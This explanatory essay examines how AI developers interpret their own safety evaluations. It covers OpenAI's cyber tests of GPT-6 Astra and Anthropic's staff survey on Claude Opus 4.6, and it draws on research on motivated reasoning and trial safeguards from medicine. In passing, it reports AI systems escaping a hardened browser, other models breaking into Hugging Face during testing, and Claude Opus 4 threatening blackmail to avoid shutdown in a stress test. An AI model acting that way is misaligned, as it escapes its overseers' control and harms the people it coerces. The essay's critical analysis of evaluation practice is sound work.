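# Motivated Interpretation of AI Safety Evaluations, and Safeguards Borrowed from Medicine

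## What is a safety evaluation of an AI model, and where does judgement enter it?

A safety evaluation of an AI model consists of a test of whether the model can or would do something dangerous, and an interpretation of the result. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run such tests on their own models before release. They look for large dangers, such as a model that could break into well-defended computer systems, speed up the building of stronger AI, or help someone make a biological weapon. Many of them have also published a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) to safeguards and decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. California now requires large developers to publish theirs,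 with fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

The developer writes the test, scores it, and decides what the score means for a product it wants to sell, so its conclusion can be wrong even if nobody lies.

### From a threat to a release decision

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026 after some delay, are a good example to follow from start to finish, because the company published several accounts of them.

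Before any testing, someone has to decide which dangers count. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the list and moved nuclear risks to a lower tier for further research. It gave reasons for both changes, and the nuclear one is hard to dispute, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But under this policy, no persuasion result can now cross a threshold, however alarming it is. The requirement that a danger be measurable also excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

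OpenAI then sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Someone at the company has to decide how many systems count as "many".

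Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. For biological weapons, the proxy may be a set of questions about laboratory work, or an uplift trial, an experiment comparing how well people do a dangerous or proxy task with and without an AI model. For Astra, one proxy was ExploitBench, in which the model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. But those flaws were already public and might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39% on that version, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

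Astra scored 100% at writing exploits for old flaws and 39% for fresh ones, and a developer could honestly report either figure as its ability to write exploits. One hoping to stay under a threshold could reasonably argue for the 39%. A worried developer could answer that 39% on fresh flaws is more frightening than 100% on old ones, especially as Astra found and used two zero-days during the testing.

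The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and fine-tuning to get the best performance a model can give in a test. OpenAI aims to match what a capable attacker could extract, using the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It still treats any single attempt as a lower bound. Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar games and involves nothing dangerous, support that caution because they show how much the set-up alone can change a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A developer who used only the standard harness would have reported a lower score without falsifying anything.

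Elicitation also takes time, and testers have less of it than they used to. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through a shared connection with a usage cap. A tester who runs out of time is far more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model doesn't have.

Most scoring involves judgement, including about how many attempts to allow. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four. The gap can be much larger for weaker models. If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Either 20% or 89% could be reported as the score, but 89% is the relevant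 figure for an attacker who can check whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't.

Testers face many more choices like this, such as whether a partial answer counts, whether a refusal counts as inability, and whether to throw out a run in which the tools crashed. Statisticians and psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices in collecting, scoring and analysing data that can change a result. Five yes-or-no choices allow 32 ways of scoring the same outputs, and if a model is near a threshold, some of the 32 may well put it above the threshold and others below.

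Next, someone compares the score with the threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which constrains the decision. But a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes the finding, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may close the matter. If it wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive" by experts. This is a sensible way to limit spending on experts, but it leaves room for selective follow-up, which means rechecking only the results that point to the unwelcome conclusion. The inquiry may end with a score that is too low because the test harness was broken, whereas a score that is too high because answers leaked into the training data will be rechecked.

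Anthropic leaves still more to argument. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Such an argument is called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual forms, in which a developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

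A rule-out, the developer's conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold, depends on the argument from inability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the argument's premise, which is that if a model does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with it. How reliable that premise is depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

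The frameworks only loosely constrain any of this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve against 65 criteria and got a median of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The criteria are strict, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they cover written commitments, not conduct. Even so, the frameworks are little help in predicting what a company will do with a given evaluation score.

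The developer then writes up its conclusion in a system card, the report it publishes with a model. Summarising the results also involves choices, such as whether to compare the model with a human expert or with last year's model, and whether to report results with safeguards on or off. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives the example of persuasion tests on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model's text scored just above the threshold for medium risk and its voice scored low, and the headline label was "Medium", which reflected the more worrying of the two results.

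The last step is to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the people who decide are largely those who answer for the company's revenue. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and an outside trust are normally told afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models. Full outside review is required only for heavily redacted reports on models that pass the company's threshold for automating AI research.

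### The same skill as selling point and as hazard

A developer wants high scores on ordinary benchmarks but has an incentive to prefer low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, even though both often measure the same skill.

Astra's perfect ExploitBench result is a clear example of this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was at Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the 100% as part of the evidence, alongside an account of delayed development and tight limits on who could use the model's advanced cyber skills. The launch announcement then uses the same 100% as a reason to buy the model, citing it in the opening paragraphs beside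 a 98% in advanced mathematics.

OpenAI did not hide the Critical finding, which the launch announcement repeats further down. The episode also counts against the simplest suspicion, that a company will always talk itself out of an unwelcome conclusion. But the evidence on Astra was overwhelming. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. Judgement matters much more for a model close to the threshold, where another week of elicitation or a different scoring rule could determine which side it falls on.

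One fair check on any developer is whether it works as hard for a high score when that score will cost it money. For its launch figures, OpenAI took the best result at any effort setting, and on ARC-AGI-3 it used its own harness and disclosed this in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how, despite the footnote, a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including through that outlet's own coverage, although the two figures came from different harnesses. To its credit, OpenAI also pushed hard on the cyber tests, running Astra without production safeguards and bringing in experts.

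A company can also change its safety rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after the company said it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical. (In the breach, a separate incident, other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.) The new rules may well be better, but when a company drafts rules already knowing the result, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the result shaped them.

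Motives can also bias an interpretation towards finding danger. Reporting a dangerous ability advertises the model as powerful and gives its developer a reputation for candour. Specialists whose job is to find hazards, or who have warned of them for years, also have reasons to read an ambiguous transcript as alarming.

### Motivated reasoning, and what it is not

Motivated reasoning means letting a preferred conclusion influence how one weighs evidence, often unknowingly. Psychologists have studied it in experiments for decades. People confuse it with several other things, and an example can help separate them. An engineer is checking a model's score against a threshold two weeks before a launch.

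An evaluator commits fraud if she knows the score is wrong and reports it anyway. She makes an honest error if she overlooks a bug in the scoring script that she would have overlooked just as easily had it pushed the score the other way. Honest errors fall in both directions, so there is no reason to expect a large number of them to favour the company overall.

Confirmation bias is closer to motivated interpretation. It means favouring what one already believes, whether or not the belief is welcome. For example, an evaluator expects a model to be harmless because the last one was, and she interprets the transcripts to fit, even if she has nothing to gain from being right.

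In motivated reasoning, what an evaluator would like to be true influences her conclusion. Suppose she hopes the model is safe. If it scores above the danger threshold, she searches the transcripts for flukes and finds some, because there are always some. If it scores below, she accepts the result without looking. She believes her conclusion, and each check she made was sound, but her checking is biased because she never thought to examine low scores the same way. A colleague who badly wants to catch a dangerous model can make the opposite mistake, looking for flukes only when the score is low.

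People usually expect the evaluation result they hope for, and a single result can almost never show whether hope or expectation influenced their interpretation. Asking them to be honest doesn't help much, because they already are. A procedure that limits the damage regardless of what anyone hopes for might help.

### Three practices from medicine

Drug companies pay for trials of their own products, so medicine has had to deal with a similar conflict of interest. Three of its practices are relevant to AI evaluations.

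An endpoint is the outcome that decides a trial, such as deaths within a year or blood pressure at twelve weeks. Investigators prespecify an endpoint by writing it down before they see the data, along with how they will measure and analyse it. This makes it harder for a company whose drug fails to prevent deaths to claim afterwards that the trial was meant to test blood pressure. An AI developer could do the same by fixing the proxy task, the elicitation effort, the scoring rule and the threshold before anyone runs the model.

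In blinded outcome assessment, the people who judge the results do not know which treatment produced them. For example, a radiologist measures a tumour on a scan without knowing whether the patient took the new drug or the old one. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be for a grader to read a transcript without knowing which model wrote it.

A data monitoring committee is independent of a clinical trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for running the trial. The committee sees results as they accumulate, usually while the sponsor's own staff cannot see how the treatments compare, and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the decision. An equivalent body for AI would see results about a model's dangers while the model was still in training, before the company had told its customers when to expect it.

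## How can honest experts read evidence in their own favour?

People can't believe whatever they want. An engineer who badly wants a model to be harmless still has to explain away bad test results, and if they are bad enough, she will accept them. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) based her explanation of motivated reasoning on this limit, and researchers still start from her account.

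According to Kunda, someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. She searches her memory for supporting facts and rules, and may combine them into a new theory. If she can't find enough support, she reluctantly drops the conclusion. A student who hopes to do well at university, for example, may remember more of her successes than her failures and decide that her personality suits academic work. Everything she remembers may be true, but she doesn't notice that she has searched only part of what she knows, or that she might have built the opposite case if she had hoped for the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

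Ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for bias. After GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser, nobody could credibly argue that it was bad at hacking. But when a model is near a threshold and there are several defensible ways to score it, an evaluator can credibly argue either side, and she will find whichever argument she looks for. Expertise helps less than one would hope, because an expert knows many ways a test can go wrong and can use them to explain away an unwelcome score.

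Wanting to be right can reduce some biases. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. It made no difference if experimenters told people about this only after they had seen the evidence, even though they had not yet given their judgement. For some other biases, such as hindsight bias, urging people to be accurate did little at any time, probably because they had no better method to switch to.

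An evaluator's sincerity doesn't prove that she is unbiased. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the wish to be accurate and the wish for a particular answer as separate motives, and the same person can have both strongly.

### What the experiments found

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. They told volunteers that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed that green meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Volunteers who hoped for green waited much longer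 before they accepted the result.

Everyone in this experiment read the strip correctly, and bias affected only when they stopped looking. In a second study, volunteers judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unfavourable, and could stop once they had made up their minds. Volunteers who disliked him stopped sooner than those who liked him. An evaluator makes the same kind of choice when she decides whether to spend another week on elicitation after a model scores low.

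A fair objection to the saliva experiment is that the volunteers may have been following their expectations rather than their hopes. Most people who feel well have good reason to think they are well, so a bad result surprises them, and it is sensible to double-check a surprising result. Kunda recounts that critics made this complaint about the whole field in the 1970s. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, still called it an important theoretical issue, and Hutmacher and colleagues list it among the field's unsolved problems. Experimenters have tried to address it by giving people a preference at random, for example by telling them that a personality test had matched them to a particular country. They still found an effect, though a small one.

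In the most famous experiment, on the death penalty, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and criticise the rest. Their paper was *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later reran the experiment, describe its design and numbers in full. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views, 24 for the death penalty and 24 against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the research methods between students so that neither finding always came with the better method.

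Supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated how well the researchers had carried out two studies, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured the death penalty 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively.

The students first saw a card with only the result of a study, and both groups reported moving towards whatever they had just read. Supporters moved 1.3 points in favour of the death penalty after the favourable result and 0.7 against it after the unfavourable one. After they had read about the methods, along with criticisms and replies, supporters reported having moved towards the death penalty whichever study they were reading, by 0.8 points for one and 0.7 for the other. Opponents moved about as far the other way. This fits Kunda's account well, because the details gave both groups material to argue for their own side,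 as the many details in a long system card could do for its readers.

Only part of this finding has held up. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points above the one that didn't (3.1 in the original), and opponents did so by 2.8 points (1.8 in the original). Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues.

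The other claim, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, has much weaker support. The students in the original experiment reported their own change of mind. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that this happens, but not often. The original experiment also lacked a control group, since every student saw both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people saw, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

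So people can call a study shoddy and still learn something from it. This is reassuring about public debate, but less so about AI evaluations, because a rule-out is a yes-or-no decision. If a reviewer leaves out an alarming test because she thinks it was badly run, the fact that it made her a bit more worried makes little difference to the outcome.

The third group of experiments comes from economics. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review work in which volunteers played the plaintiff or defendant in a legal dispute and negotiated a settlement. Both sides tended to think a fair outcome was one that favoured them, which made deadlock more likely. Babcock and Loewenstein trace this bias to people evaluating information selectively.

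The experimenters had assigned the roles at random. This answers much of the objection to the saliva test, because the volunteers had no old opinions about the case that could explain the difference between the two sides. A newly assigned role was enough to bias their judgement. The experimenters also found that correcting the bias could reduce deadlock, and they found similarly biased judgements of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The main weakness is that they were reviewing their own and their coauthors' studies. Other economists' bargaining experiments are broadly consistent with theirs, although people in some settings are too pessimistic about their prospects.

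These experiments show that ordinary people, with small stakes and no intention to deceive, judge favourable and unfavourable evidence by different standards. None of the volunteers was a professional evaluator with a model to release, though the experiments on paid auditors, which a later section covers, come closer to that situation.

### How honest rechecking changes a count

Small differences in checking can have large effects. Suppose a team runs a model 100 times on a test of dangerous behaviour, and the model behaves unsafely in 50 of the runs. A grader reads each transcript and has a 20% chance of misjudging it, whether the run was safe or unsafe. On average she will flag 40 of the 50 unsafe runs and wrongly flag 10 of the 50 safe ones, for a total of 50 flags, which happens to match the true number of unsafe runs.

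Suppose the team finds this number alarming and asks another grader, who is just as accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first grader's, to recheck the flagged runs. She confirms 80% of the 40 that really are unsafe, which is 32, and 20% of the 10 false alarms, which is 2. The team then reports 34 unsafe runs, so the model passes if the threshold was 40.

If the second grader instead rereads all 100 runs and her readings replace the first ones, the total is 50 again. If a team that suspects the model is dangerous rechecks only the runs that passed, it will flag 16 more and report 66.

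| What the team does | Runs it reports as unsafe | Unsafe runs it misses | Safe runs it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every run once | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Then rechecks only the flagged runs | 34 | 18 | 2 |
| Then rechecks every run and uses the second reading | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Then rechecks only the runs that passed | 66 | 2 | 18 |

Nobody has lied in any of these cases, and every grader was equally careful. Each row has 20 mistakes in total, and rechecking one side only moves mistakes to the other. Rechecking also feels like good practice at the time. After the recheck, 32 of the 34 flagged runs really are unsafe, so anyone who looks through them will find them convincing. The 18 unsafe runs that the team missed are among the unflagged runs, which nobody is going to check.

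Selective follow-up can still be the right thing to do. Suppose the behaviour is rare, and only 20 runs out of 1,000 are unsafe. The first grader will flag 16 of those and also 196 safe runs, or 212 in total. Rechecking only the flagged runs brings the total down to 52, which is still too high but much closer to the true figure of 20. A team that expects mostly false alarms has a good reason to check its alarms, so an outsider can't conclude from one recheck that the team is biased.

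If the team knows how often its graders make mistakes, though, it can use a better method. It can subtract the error rate from the share of runs flagged, then divide by one minus twice the error rate. This gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 50%, in the first example and (0.212 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 2%, in the second. Both are correct, and the team doesn't have to recheck anything once it knows the error rate. To measure that rate, it has to reread some of the runs that passed and some that didn't.

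### From biased people to biased companies

A company can lean towards one answer even if none of its staff do any motivated reasoning. Kovarik makes the general argument in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. Bankruptcy is the worst financial outcome for a company, so a company that cared only about money would treat the end of the world and its own bankruptcy as equally bad. Almost every employee would disagree, but Kovarik claims that the company could still act as if the two were equally bad, without anyone planning it.

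Hiring could lead a company's experts to underestimate a risk even if they are all honest. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10%, and people's honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. If only people with estimates below 10% are willing to work at the company, or get through its interviews, the average estimate among its staff will be 5%, even though nobody has changed their mind to suit their employer. Staff can then become more confident in their estimates when they find that their colleagues agree.

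Kovarik also describes how a company could discourage dissent. An employee who objects may be replaced by someone who won't, so objecting seems pointless unless many people do it together. And if recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know only one, nobody will recognise it.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Kovarik offers them only to show that this could happen, and accepts that the overall effect inside real companies might even favour responsible behaviour. In the comments, an OpenAI employee agreed that selective hiring is very real, saying that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave because they feel sidelined or stressed. The employee doubted that compartmentalising information had mattered much so far, since it had rarely happened and didn't seem to determine whether many people worried about extinction.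 Another commenter thought Kovarik had missed something at least as important, which is that many staff see their company's survival as good for the world because they believe it will use its power better than its rivals would.

An evaluator may believe that a model's success will make everyone safer. That belief may well be right in some cases, but it is also a strong source of bias because it doesn't feel like self-interest. Someone who would be ashamed to shade a result for money may find it easier to give the model the benefit of the doubt for the sake of safety.

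Outsiders still ask about money first, and people at Anthropic have argued about it in public. When a philosopher left a grant-making foundation to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, a critic asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company. The critic argued that anyone whose job might lead them to call a model unsafe should first make sure that saying so won't cost them a fortune. The philosopher agreed that the shares could bias his judgement. He also pointed out the simpler problem that what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world, even if the shareholder's judgement is unbiased. His reasons for taking the shares included the good he could do by giving money away, as well as security and helping his family. He planned to accept them for now, keep his finances healthy enough that he could afford to leave, and reconsider if his role changed.

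An Anthropic employee who holds equity wasn't persuaded by the critic. The employee had never noticed thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. Friends, colleagues and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were, the employee believed, far stronger influences. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

That reader has a point. If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, so failing to notice it is very weak evidence that it isn't there. But the employee could easily be right that money matters less than company. Hutmacher and colleagues think the best predictor of how strongly people reason towards a conclusion may be how much it matters to their identity, although they want more research. If so, paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would remove one source of bias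 and leave a bigger one in place. Promising the shares to charity would also leave a bias, because the donor would still want the price to go up.

Loyalty to a group also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If three reviewers each defer a little to the same respected colleague, agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who judged independently. The colleague may then notice that everyone agrees and become even more confident.

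Deadlines make this worse. Kunda reports that people relied more on first impressions and stereotypes when experimenters hurried them. Hurry can favour a finding of either safety or danger, depending on the first impression. If the last five models were harmless and the launch is close, testers' first impression is likely to be that this one is harmless too, and those who now get days instead of weeks have less chance to discover otherwise.

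Hardly anyone has directly measured how much motivated reasoning occurs inside AI companies. There are experiments on students and online volunteers, some informed speculation, and a few employees' accounts of their own thinking, which are a very poor guide to unconscious bias. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, described in the next section, shows experts judging their own company's model, but it wasn't an experiment on bias. It seems very likely that motivated reasoning affects some safety evaluations, because it affects people nearly everywhere that psychologists have looked, but nobody can say whether it typically changes conclusions a little or a lot.

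### Researchers who expect danger

All these mechanisms can also affect a researcher who has spent years warning about AI. Most of her friends may share her fears, and she may see herself as one of the few people brave enough to face the truth.

Theories about AI risk leave her a lot of room for interpretation. People develop reliable intuitions when they get quick and clear feedback, as chess players and firefighters do, and nobody gets such feedback on the long-term effects of machines that don't exist yet. Even the layout of an argument can determine the answer. Suppose a writer says that six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and gives each a 60% chance. The risk is then 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If another writer says that six things must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, and also gives each a 60% chance, the risk is about 95%. Thoughtful people have published estimates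 using both layouts, and their results differ by roughly that much. Neither layout is dishonest, but each favours a conclusion that its author may already have held.

Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that its makers didn't intend, has drawn the most detailed criticism of this kind. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests models for danger, compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and never worked out a strong theory of what they were looking for. Someone who longs to talk to a chimpanzee will remember the time it made the right sign and forget many of the times it didn't. Summerfield and colleagues see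 a risk of the same mistakes in scheming research, where researchers can accept a striking transcript in place of a hypothesis and a control condition.

In an Anthropic experiment that illustrates the dispute, researchers gave each model access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the lead author, Aengus Lynch, on how the team arrived at this scenario. When a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers closed it off, perhaps by adding that the chief executive was on a plane. They repeated this until the harmful option was the best one left.

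This looks a lot like waiting for the strip to turn green. It is also a good method for finding out whether a model will ever blackmail someone, and Lynch says openly that he wanted a shocking demonstration. He adds that the model could always have accepted being replaced. But much of the press coverage wrongly treated the result as evidence of how often models blackmail people in normal use. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, replied that they had always said prominently that this was a stress test, and that they shouldn't necessarily be blamed for misreadings.

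Other researchers thought the criticism too broad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, complained of being lumped in with weaker work, though Summerfield and colleagues had praised his team's study for its strong control condition. They also say that some of the papers they discuss are free of some of these faults. Their critique is about methods, and we would expect weak controls from researchers who wanted to find scheming, but also from researchers in a hurry or computer scientists with little training in experimental design.

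The critics have motives too. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, took the critique as confirmation that the evaluations were designed to grab headlines. The critique had instead concluded that the risk deserves better science because it may be serious.

Missing a real danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm, which is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, for instance by setting a lower threshold. Some people would use the same argument to defend a lean towards danger when reading the evidence, but it doesn't justify reporting 66 unsafe runs when there were 50. Whoever decides on the release may then add a second margin of safety, not knowing that the evaluators have already added one.

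## How have developers read ambiguous results in their own safety reports?

The best-documented example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. The company had to decide whether the model could do the job of one of its junior researchers. It decided that the model couldn't, based mainly on the answers of sixteen employees, five of whom had originally said it could.

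### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic worries that if AI can do AI research, progress might become too fast for its safety checks to keep up. It therefore set a capability threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model that crosses it needs strong protection against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic must also explain in detail what could go wrong if the model pursued its own goals, and how the company has reduced that risk.

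Anthropic had built automated tests for this threshold, each with a cut-off score. If a model scored below the cut-off, the company could be fairly confident that it hadn't crossed the threshold. But Opus 4.6 beat most of the cut-offs. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613 against a cut-off of 0.6, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. On another task, with an experimental set-up, it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to make it run 300 times faster. The model fell short on a few tests, including one on writing a compiler, where it passed 66% of the harder checks against a cut-off of 90%.

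Beating the cut-offs doesn't prove that a model has crossed the threshold. The tests consist of short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher has to spend weeks on vague ones, so a model could do well on the tests and still be unable to do the job. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the tests one-sided, because the company treats a low score as evidence of safety and responds to a high score by looking for evidence elsewhere.

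Anthropic got an ambiguous result when it asked sixteen technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software that helps a model work through long tasks). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6.

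Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't said "unlikely", because several of them had given other answers that didn't seem to fit. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said it had made them only slightly more productive. After the follow-up, Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

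This follow-up was selective and could only lower the number. If five of the sixteen people misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may well have done so too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one, but nobody seems to have asked them.

Other answers might also have looked odd to someone looking for inconsistencies. The median respondent said that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%. If all sixteen answered that question, at least eight reported a doubling or more, and at least three of those eight were among the eleven who called replacement unlikely. These answers are consistent, since a tool can double someone's output without being able to replace them. But the answers that prompted the follow-up weren't all contradictory either. Anthropic had asked what the model could do after three months of improvements to its tools, so a person could consistently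 say that it wasn't much help to them yet but would be soon.

Anthropic has a decent case, since checking only the alarms makes sense when most of them are likely to be false. If the company had strong independent reasons to think the model was nowhere near replacing a researcher, five people who disagreed had probably misread the question. But Anthropic was much less confident than that. It wrote in the same system card that its rule-out was "more tenuous than for any previous model", that it was in a "gray zone", and that models in the near future would very probably cross the threshold.

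Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many "yes" answers would be too many. It says it would expect many, across most or all of its research areas, from a model that had crossed the threshold. Five of the sixteen answers (31%) were "yes", which some people would call many.

The choice of respondents also matters. Anthropic's earlier surveys covered the staff who used its models most heavily, but this one deliberately included others. Anthropic fairly explained the trade-off, which is that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model don't know what it can do. The change makes it hard to compare the new answers with the old ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that its productivity figures were lower than in the surveys of heavy users.

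The February risk report omitted most of this detail. Its summary reads, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" and described the model as far from being able to automate research in key fields. That description could be accurate even if the model was close to replacing a junior researcher, because automating a whole field is much harder. But the survey was one of the main pieces of evidence for both conclusions, and someone who read only the summary would not have learned that nearly a third of the participants had first answered differently.

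### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed this part of the risk report and saw the survey questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an unusually detailed outside check on how a developer ruled out a risk.

Its most damaging point is that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that 0 of 16 thought it would happen. A 40% chance is far too high to rule out the possibility. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any probability.

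The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referring to the company's next level of safeguards, ASL-4, and told staff in bold at the top that their answers would be a main input on whether to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could easily tell which answer the company expected, and that the other answer would count towards ruling in ASL-4.

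METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they may have overrated Opus 4.6, and the company's conclusion would be better supported than it looks. METR itself concluded only that such self-assessments are unreliable.

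One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but Anthropic had still counted the person as a "no". METR called this a miscount. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report, and published a second version of its review that took the expected correction into account.

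| Problem with the survey or its summary | METR's rating | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "<50% chance" | Significant | Hides how much risk staff saw |
| Staff may misjudge what AI does for their work | Significant | Unclear |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Model looks less capable |
| Only staff with alarming answers got a follow-up | Minor | Model looks less capable |
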